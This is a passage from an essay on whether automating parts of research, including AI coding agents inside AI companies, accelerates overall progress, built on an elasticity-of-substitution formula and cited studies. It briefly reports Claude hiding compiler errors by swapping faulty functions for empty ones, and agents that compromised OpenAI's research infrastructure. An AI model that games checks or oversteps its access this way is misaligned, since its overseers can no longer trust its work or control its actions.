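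Suppose robots nevertheless did all bench work for free, and bench work had previously made up 30% of research spending. In the formula from the opening section, research per dollar would be 1.4 times as high at σ = 0 and about twice as high at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 or above, the formula sets no limit on the increase, but furnaces, microscopes and materials would still cost money.

Robots also cannot make cells divide faster or shorten a clinical trial. A laboratory can avoid some of this waiting by running many experiments at once, if none depends on another's result. But in a closed loop, each round has to wait for the one before. GPT-5 could test about 6,000 mixtures in each round, but it needed those results before it could improve on them.

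Better reasoning can replace some experiments. The A-Lab's software recorded which ingredients had reacted with each other and used this record to skip recipes whose results it could infer. Szymanski and colleagues found that this could reduce the number of recipes to search by up to 80%. The reduction was largest where many recipes led to the same intermediate products. The software could make these inferences only after the robots had observed the reactions.

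## AI coding tools in software companies and among scientists

Erdil and Barnett's most recent example of automation was programming tools built on large language models. These tools have improved a great deal since spring 2025. Bottlenecks are unusually easy to look for in software, because programmers' systems record almost every step between writing code and publishing it.

Many programmers keep these records on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. A programmer saves each small set of related changes as a "commit". When she finishes a new feature or a fix, she opens a "pull request" to ask her colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the project. Occasionally the project's owners publish a "release", a numbered version that people can install.

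### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete, which became widely available in 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, which spread in early 2025, edit and run code while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, available since mid-2025, work on a task alone and submit a finished pull request.

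Developers chose when to adopt a tool, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead, especially if people tend to try new tools at the start of a busy period. The economists therefore compared each adopter with a similar developer who had also opened a pull request, exactly one year earlier. They repeated the analysis for two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting increase in commits. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, ended up making 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for users of interactive agents.

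The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the three effects together.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
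| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to complementarity. In their model, each step combines the previous step's output with people's effort, so ten times as much code is of limited use to a team that can't review ten times as much. They estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 0.25, which means the two inputs are strong complements. According to their formula, a tool that only wrote unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, presumably because they also help with later steps, such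 as preparing pull requests.

The economists call their model highly stylised and the estimate only suggestive. They fitted it to the autocomplete figures alone, and the low value of σ depends heavily on the first step, where 228% more lines became only 51% more files. Lines are the easiest of these measures to inflate, because AI tools often write longer code than a person would. The economists reply that programmers had to accept each autocomplete suggestion, but a programmer may well accept twenty lines where she would have written ten. The number of releases, by contrast, can understate an increase in output, because a team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year however much it puts into each one.

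Releases may also have risen less than code simply because writing code was only a small part of the work. Without autonomous agents, lines of code rose about 10.7-fold and releases 1.3-fold. The formula from the opening section gives this result at σ = 0 if writing code used to take up about a quarter of the work, or at σ = 1 if it used to take up 11%. We would need records of how programmers spent their time to tell which is right.

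### From releases to users

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps and their users, since a release matters little if nobody uses it. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play partly recovered after a long decline. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

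Use of new apps did not rise with their number. The economists added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly flat for Apple and Google and continued to fall for Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Many of the extra apps may have been bad, or they may have been good but gone unnoticed. People have limited time to spend on their phones, and only a few apps can appear at the top of search results. The data don't show which explanation is right, and there is no comparison group of app stores without AI. Either way, the additional code mostly failed to reach users. The figures exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where a manager may have asked for a feature before anyone wrote it.

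### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

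The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with enough data, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features rose at least as fast as routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

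AI probably caused much of the increase, but the size of its effect is uncertain. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

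Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than others of the same size from the same author.

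So the company partly replaced human review with AI review, and its output continued to grow. If the AI reviews were good enough, the company was able to automate this bottleneck away. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But a badly designed program can work for years before anyone has to change it, and the records do not show security flaws or how much the new features were worth to customers.

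He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company should expect. The company they studied put no limit on spending on AI tools, encouraged its staff to experiment and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Average spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

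### A trial that became hard to repeat

Randomised trials produced conflicting results even before coding agents became common. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company experiments with 4,867 developers and found that autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Quartz (2026) reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster.

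The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is now mainly of historical interest, but it does suggest that programmers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. It also fits the small gains in older projects at He and colleagues' company, since someone who already knows a large program well may need little help and may have to correct an AI system that does not know it well.

METR's follow-up study found some evidence that newer tools saved time, but METR considered the result unreliable. According to Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?*, more participants dropped out because they did not want to give up AI. If AI halved the working time of five developers and made no difference to five others, and the first five refused to work without it, the trial would include only the other five and find no effect. The follow-up therefore probably underestimated the benefit. The refusals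 alone do not show how large the benefit is, because the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI has sped up some programming projects far more than these averages suggest. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the translation took 11 days and would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. If he is right, AI made the project about 33 times as fast. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model he used, so he has an interest in the result.

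Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, Claude, and tried them on three files. Then dozens of copies of Claude translated the remaining files in parallel. For each file, one copy wrote the new version and two others checked it for faults. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 copies of Claude divided up and corrected. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

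The rewrite of Bun avoided the usual bottlenecks because people had already done the other work. Programmers normally have to decide what a program should do, which Brooks considered the essential part of the job, but the old program had already settled almost all of those decisions. Programmers also have to check that the new code is right. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calls the tests a crucial factor, because they were in a third language and could check the new version as easily as the old one. Bun also already had users, who downloaded it more than 22 million times a month.

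Sumner still had to watch for mistakes in the process. At one stage, Claude made the errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds. But he could correct the instructions once instead of repairing thousands of lines himself.

Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison found signs of it in his own copy. According to Sumner, startup was 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. A good translation should go unnoticed, but this also means that the project produced a more reliable version of an existing program rather than a new one.

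Some research resembles the Bun project in that software can check the results. It can check a mathematician's formal proof, or test whether an engineer's faster version of an algorithm still gives the same answers. AI could speed up such work enormously without waiting for human reviewers. A biologist looking for the cause of a disease has no such tests, and creating them would be most of the research.

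### Scientists and their papers

Scientists also use AI to write code, but they usually need the code to answer a research question. Iyer, a research assistant, divides empirical research into choosing a question, running experiments, analysing data, writing and publishing. Iyer thinks AI can cut some writing jobs from days to hours and do much of the data analysis, but helps least with choosing a question worth asking. This opinion is based partly on personal experience, though it is consistent with Benjamin Jones's description of how economists work.

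Cheap AI labour may also be less useful than the same number of hours of human work. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR compare AI agents that improve algorithms to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the lower branches. They estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a professional could in a week. But running the agent again would not produce another week's worth of improvements, because it would already have found most of those it was able to find.

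The number of papers is a poor measure of how much AI has helped science, much as lines of code are a poor measure of software. The Social Catalyst Lab's Project APE at the University of Zurich uses AI agents to choose a policy question, download and analyse data, and write the paper. Such a system could multiply the number of papers without adding much to what economists know. More papers per scientist would be good evidence of faster progress only if the papers were as sound and original as before and scientists had not all moved to the topics that AI handles most easily.

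AI's help with language makes the number of papers even harder to interpret. Iyer cites an estimate that language models were used in about 10% of papers across 300 journals, most often in papers from countries where English is not an official language. A Brazilian chemist who no longer spends a week correcting her English saves that time. But if she uses it to write up a minor result that she would otherwise have left unpublished, the number of papers rises more than the amount of knowledge.

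Journals are also short of reviewers, like the company in He and colleagues' study. Peer review already takes more than 100 days on average. Kostakos argues in *Ignore the Writing* (2026) that one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers can no longer treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful work.

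Iyer describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which more submissions exhaust reviewers and make their judgements less accurate. This encourages authors to send weak papers to good journals in the hope of a lucky decision, which increases submissions further. AI could break this cycle by reviewing papers too, and Kostakos expects that in the long run it will both write and review them. One commercial service already checks a paper's mathematics, citations and figures in under an hour for $50. But it cannot repeat a laboratory experiment, so a reviewer who doubts the data would still have to wait for somebody to do that.

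### Have organisations had time to adapt?

It may be too early to use any of this as evidence for bottlenecks, since coding agents became common only in 2025. Code can also take months to reach a release, as Quartz points out, and Demirer and colleagues measured releases only up to 30 weeks after adoption.

The objection applies most strongly to what Erdil and Barnett wrote about language models. When their essay appeared in spring 2025, interactive agents had only just arrived and autonomous ones were barely available. The benefits Erdil and Barnett could have observed came mostly from autocomplete and chatbots, and a marginal benefit from those is weak evidence of how much tools that can do more of the job would help.

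The gains have grown since. At He and colleagues' company, developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first used AI. In a separate month-by-month estimate, their number of pull requests was 1.51 times its pre-AI level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. He and colleagues compare this with the investment in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which paid off only after companies had reorganised and their staff had learned new skills.

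Demirer and colleagues found a different reason for the growth when they studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on the number of commits they made fell after an initial burst and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not improve during the period, showed no later increase. Better models therefore seem to explain more of the growth than practice does, although autocomplete users also had less to learn than developers managing an agent.

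The company's records are not enough to settle this, because developers' use of AI was increasing in the same months that better models appeared. When He and colleagues tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases.

Under either explanation, a study of the first few months would underestimate the eventual gain, but the two have different implications for Erdil and Barnett's argument. If developers mainly needed practice, today's tools could still produce much larger gains without any new automation. If they mainly needed better models, the gains came from AI doing more of the work, or doing it better, and further gains may not come until AI takes over more steps.

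Adapting can also mean automating the next bottleneck, as the company in He and colleagues' study did when it gave much of its reviewing to AI. One would expect this of a company whose tasks are complements. As with laboratory robots, slow adaptation and complementarity are hard to separate as explanations.

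## Companies where AI writes most of the code for building AI

If AI tools can speed up a whole field of research, the companies that build them should see the effect first. Their staff use new models before customers do, and many already know how to program. Slow adoption could plausibly explain the lack of a speedup in biology laboratories, but it explains much less here. These companies also do AI research themselves, so evidence from them bears directly on Erdil and Barnett's conclusion that AI research is probably not an exception.

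### From an idea to a result

Suppose a researcher thinks a language model could process long documents with less computation if it skipped most of the text at each step. She has to decide whether the idea is worth her time, then design an experiment to test it on a small model. She rewrites part of the model's code and starts a training run. The run crashes, so she looks for the fault and starts again. Once a run finishes, she has to judge whether the new model did better because of her idea or for some other reason.

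Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and they described much the same cycle. It often contains smaller cycles, because a bug or a strange result needs its own hypothesis and small experiment. Six of the eight stressed the importance of the initial choice of what to work on, but their descriptions suggest that this takes little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging take far more. One participant expected a fairly complex method to need five rounds of debugging.

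Owen could not quantify the time spent planning because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments. But some participants' accounts of their work implied that AI able to run well-defined experiments and fix errors might take over half of their working hours.

Most of them did not expect such AI soon. Two predicted that within five years agents would write code and carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions. Another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. About two years later, researchers at the leading companies were using agents roughly like these daily.

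One participant doubted that automating the coding would help original research much, because a researcher who writes the code herself notices every decision and later needs that knowledge to work out what went wrong. If this is right, a researcher who saves an hour on coding also loses some of the understanding she needs to interpret the result.

More recent data describe what the agents do rather than how people spend their days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's categories to sort the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August their output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part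 of it. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Token counts don't measure researchers' time, which might now go mostly to planning because agents do so little of it.

### What the companies count

AI companies have published several measures of how much of this work AI now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the share of the company's code that its model Claude writes. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports a broader measure that Anthropic announced in September. All the figures in the table are companies' measurements of their own work.

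| Company | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of code added to its main codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) |
| Google | New code that AI generated | 50% (reported in early 2026) |
| OpenAI | Days of work by agents for each day of work by people in its research organisation | 3.1 (August 2026) |
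| OpenAI | Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person had to intervene | Over half (the six months before September 2026) |

Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The current figure excludes scripts and experimental code that never reach production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when that code is included. Both figures measure the share of lines, so lines that took a researcher a week of thought count the same as lines that load a file.

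The 26% figure comes closer to measuring research. It uses a scale, also from Epoch AI, that runs from level 0, where people work without AI, to level 5, where AI works alone. At level 3, Claude does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports that more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3 by August, but Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. In February, it had led less than 1% of the work. Both the code and research figures can be true because Claude can write most of the code while people still closely direct most of the research.

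Google describes its own research similarly but more vaguely. Chan and colleagues quote the company as saying that it uses AI, to different degrees, in almost all work on coding, technical design or research ideation.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and agents had failed at other tasks altogether. Both a one-sentence correction and an hour of repairs counted as interventions. Another AI system judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

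OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but in less than a year AI labour has gone from a small expense to one comparable with a salary.

People have found new uses for AI, as they did for DNA sequencing, so the rising cost may not mean that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so nobody would have done it.

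### Fifty-two times as fast at one exercise

Anthropic gives every new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

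These multiples measure the speed of the finished code, so they do not mean that a researcher with Claude works 52 times as fast. They also depend on how inefficient the code was at the start, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real gains in training speed. Many engineers have already looked for waste in a company's most important training code, which leaves less for Claude to find.

Broader measures show smaller gains. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the company's March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

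Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, also notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. The programmers in METR's trial, after all, believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

The gain in overall progress is even smaller. In a September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it could attribute to AI.

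Whether this points to strong bottlenecks depends on what share of AI research spending goes to the work that AI improved. Staff may account for well under half of that spending, because AI companies also spend heavily on hardware. The table applies the formula from the opening section to three sets of assumptions. In the first column of results, optimising code accounts for 5% of research spending and really does become 52 times as productive. In the other two, research staff account for either a quarter or half of the spending, and all of them become four times as productive.

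| σ | Code optimisation: s = 0.05, λ = 52 | Staff: s = 0.25, λ = 4 | Staff: s = 0.5, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

If staff make up a quarter of the cost, research does not double at any value of σ in the table. If they make up half, it doubles only when σ is at least 1, assuming the survey answers were right. If staff had become only twice as productive, research at that share would rise to 1.5 times its earlier level at σ = 2, and less at every lower value. We would therefore expect no doubling across most of the plausible range, including values at which research tasks are good substitutes.

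The code optimisation result rules out very little, because the exercise does not measure a real 52-fold gain. A real gain of that size would be more informative, because at σ = 2 it would have more than tripled research per dollar, which would be hard to miss.

The formula also puts an upper limit on the gains from better coding alone. Suppose staff make up half of research spending and spend half of their time coding and debugging, as some of Owen's participants seemed to. Coding is then 25% of costs, and if it became free, research per dollar would rise by a factor of 1.33 at σ = 0 and 1.78 at σ = 0.5. So a company whose tasks are at least moderately complementary could automate all of its programming without doubling its progress.

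### How much faster would researchers have to work?

The productivity gain needed to double overall progress is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that it would take roughly ten times the gain the company observed. Ten times a fourfold gain would make researchers about 40 times as productive.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, finds this hard to believe. It argues in its essay that progress would much more than double if people really worked 40 times as fast, and guesses that working about five times as fast would be enough to double it. By that estimate, a true fourfold gain in March would already have brought Anthropic close to a doubling. The essay's author states in the title that he or she would expect powerful AI much sooner if the survey answers were accurate.

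Under the formula, the two estimates are closer than they look. At σ = 0.5, doubling research per dollar takes a 40-fold gain in researcher productivity if staff make up about 35% of spending, but only a fivefold gain if they make up about 53%. A fairly ordinary disagreement about budgets could therefore produce an eightfold disagreement about how productive researchers need to become.

Part of the difference may also come from what counts as progress. Some improvement in AI comes from training on more hardware, and faster researchers do not speed up that part. If it accounted for half of all progress, the other half would have to triple in speed for the overall pace to double.

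### The work left for people

As Claude wrote more code, Anthropic's engineers could not review it as fast as Claude produced it, a problem the software company in He and colleagues' study also had. Anthropic now calls human review a new bottleneck, citing Amdahl's law. Like the software company, Anthropic has responded by having an AI reviewer read every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

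Anthropic has also accumulated far more ideas, tools and proposals than it can pursue. This suggests that ideas in general are no longer scarce there, if they ever were, and that the company is instead short of good judgement about which ones to pursue and of the means to test them.

Agents have removed some bottlenecks instead of moving them. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also added considerable hardware over the same period, which alone would allow more experiments.

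Choosing what to do next is harder to automate, though AI is improving at it. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments from real work in which a person took an unhelpful detour. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestion with the person's choice. It judged the suggestion better in 51% of cases for the best model in November 2025 and 64% for the best model in April 2026.

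These were moments when the person had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the person's choice only about 20% of the time. Claude could therefore be useful for a second opinion even if it isn't ready to make these choices itself. A company that let it decide everything would avoid some bad choices but make many new ones.

### With and without a score to aim for

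AI agents have done best at research when somebody else has defined success. In one Anthropic project, agents worked on how a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 total hours of work, for about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

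The agents designed all of the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. Drug research has a similar and familiar difficulty, since a molecule can do well in a laboratory test and fail in patients. Agents that can run hundreds of experiments against a score will find whatever raises it, so the score has to predict what the researchers want.

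*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents with less specific goals. The agents did all of the engineering on two research questions that human researchers had also studied. Those researchers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and the judges had their own answers to compare with. But the agents could do everything that Owen's participants had expected to be easy to automate, and this was not enough to produce research that specialists would accept. Counting the code the agents wrote would not have shown that their research was rejected.

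Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks this gap will persist. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that agents are good at improving a single number, whereas a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training lies in gaining the final 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. He compares the present excitement with earlier hopes for AutoML, software that automatically searched for better model designs but never changed his own job.

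Lambert also doubts that companies can make good use of ever more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on parts of her problem, and some people can manage thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks a day. Agents based on the same model also tend to come up with the same solutions. OpenAI's average of 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work is well below the level at which he expects the gains to run out, although its heaviest users must be much closer to that level.

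Anthropic argues that AI seldom advances through brilliant ideas. New designs as important as the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Even if Claude never learned to choose what to research, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

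Lambert agrees that AI will make companies much better at incremental improvement, and Anthropic agrees that people still choose better goals. They disagree about how far incremental work can go before it needs a new idea. If Anthropic is right about the past, routine work made up a large share of the cost of research, and automating it should eventually speed up progress. Lambert expects progress to look closer to a straight line.

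### A steady line on Epoch's index

The most useful outside measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

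AI coding agents cannot have caused this change, because the faster trend was already under way when Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their attempts succeed.

From 2024 to September 2026, Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing over 80% of it. The index rose by about 14 to 16 points a year during that time, with no obvious acceleration.

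A sceptic can reasonably see this as another case like those Erdil and Barnett cite, in which researchers automate a major task and little changes overall, but the same line is also consistent with a large effect. Suppose each additional point on the index takes 5% more research than the last. After a year's rise of 15 points, the next point takes about 2.1 times as much research, so research has to roughly double every year to keep the line straight. If companies doubled their staff and hardware over the year, AI tools may have added nothing. If they increased staff and hardware only enough for 1.5 times as much research, the tools must have supplied a further factor of about 1.4. The line looks the same in both cases, as it did for computer chips.

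Scarce hardware could also offset a gain. If agents let researchers prepare twice as many experiments but the company can run only a few more, the rest have to wait. OpenAI says hardware already limits its progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

Safety measures also slowed some research in 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Any slowdown from such measures would partly offset an acceleration from better tools, whether or not research tasks are complements.

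The index's points come from a statistical comparison of test scores, so a gain from 150 to 160 is not necessarily as useful, or as hard to achieve, as one from 130 to 140. Progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. Anthropic says the length of tasks that models can complete is now doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, and describes this as accelerating progress.

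### Too early to show?

The steady line is weak evidence about the effect of agents, mainly because their heaviest use is so recent. At the start of 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used them only modestly, and until June the company's research agents together worked fewer hours than its people did. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February. Researchers also have to test their ideas before a training run, which can take three months or more, and test the finished model afterward. Most models on the index in September 2026 therefore came from research that people did with much weaker tools.

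A single model can also make progress look faster than it is. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses an apparent jump on Anthropic's own version of the index when Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026. AI may have started to speed up AI research, or Mythos Preview may simply have been larger than the company's previous models, as leaked information suggested. A company can make that jump in size once by spending more on hardware, and progress would then return to a slower pace.

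The technology writer Ramez Naam doubted that the jump was as large as it looked. He rescaled Anthropic's scores to match Epoch AI's public ones, and the result was less impressive. His analysis has weaknesses, since he had Claude do the rescaling and the score it used for one older model does not match the published one, though most of the others do. But his main concern is fair, because a company may tune its models to the tests it uses internally, and its own index would then rise faster than an outsider's.

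Anthropic says AI already makes it move much faster. OpenAI says that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments. Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, conclude that the gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching that level.

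These opinions come from staff at AI companies, who can see unreleased models and failed experiments that outsiders cannot. But their employers profit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. The companies' surveys and success rates measure how much faster people complete tasks, which may be a poor guide to how much sooner the next model arrives.

Two METR researchers who study this feedback think its most uncertain part is the effect of better models on the rate of improvement in AI software. They say AI companies could release much more of the relevant data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to disclose some of it, including how they divide research spending among people, hardware for experiments and hardware for running AI researchers. The calculations above could then use real cost shares instead of assumed ones.

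## What the six cases show together

In all six cases, machines made part of the research much faster or cheaper, but overall progress did not explode. The table compares the cases. Brackets mark unmeasured values that were assumed or inferred in earlier calculations.

| Case | What machines took over | Improvement in that task | Cost share beforehand | Change in final output | What became the limit |
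|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing | Calculating regressions | About 30,000 times faster | Unknown (just under 10%) | Unknown, probably less than tenfold | Finding good questions, data and concepts |
| Chip design | Layout, choice of logic gates, some checking | About 300 times more gates per designer, by the industry's estimate | Unknown | Density kept doubling about every two years | Verification, building factories |
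| Drug research | DNA sequencing | 180,000 to 1,000,000 times cheaper | Unknown (1%) | New drugs per dollar fell about 100-fold by 2010, then levelled off | Predicting what works in patients, human trials |
| Robotic laboratories | Preparing, measuring and choosing experiments | Over 30 times more data in one system, otherwise unknown | Unknown (30%) | Unknown for science as a whole | Furnace time, identifying samples |
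| AI coding tools | Writing code | 10.7 times more lines, without autonomous agents | Unknown (11% to 25%) | 1.3 times as many releases | Human review, users' attention |
| AI companies | Most coding, some experiments | Staff about 4 times as productive, by their own estimate | Unknown (25% to 50%) | No sustained doubling of the pace | Review, judgement, hardware |

### Which cases can reveal σ

Nobody has measured the cost share in any of the six cases, which is a serious gap because the expected gain depends on that share as well as on σ, the elasticity of substitution. A very large improvement can still be informative. For a task with a 10% share, doubling research per dollar requires an 11-fold improvement if σ is 2 and a 1,000-fold improvement if σ is 1. If σ is below about 0.85, no improvement in that task alone can double research per dollar.

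Calculation and sequencing, which improved by a factor of about 30,000 or more, are therefore the most useful cases. If economics has become at most ten times as productive, σ is no higher than about 1.2, or about 1.5 if regression took up only 1% of an economist's budget. Sequencing gives a similar upper limit, between 1.25 and 1.5. Both cases rule out a σ of 2, at which scientists would have replaced most other research with cheap calculation or sequencing. Erdil and Barnett's argument requires σ to be below 1, which neither case shows.

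Most of the AI coding studies cannot narrow down σ because, without known cost shares, their results fit a wide range of values. Demirer and colleagues instead estimated σ at 0.25 by comparing how much output grew at successive steps. This method can work with smaller improvements, but their estimate depends on whether lines of code fairly measure output at the first step.

Chip design improved enough for the case to be informative, but nobody knows how dense chips would have become without the design tools. Robotic laboratories are still too rare to have affected the output of any whole field.

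### Four rival explanations

A small cost share explains several of the cases as well as complementarity does. With sequencing at 1% of the cost of drug research, even a σ of 1 predicts a gain too small to notice. The same explanation fits AI coding tools if writing code took up about a tenth of the work, and it probably fits the AI companies too. But it holds only if σ is not far above 1. At σ = 2, a millionfold improvement in sequencing would have multiplied output by 10,000. A small share is also less convincing for chips, because design was the expensive part of developing a new one, and it cannot explain why drug research became less productive.

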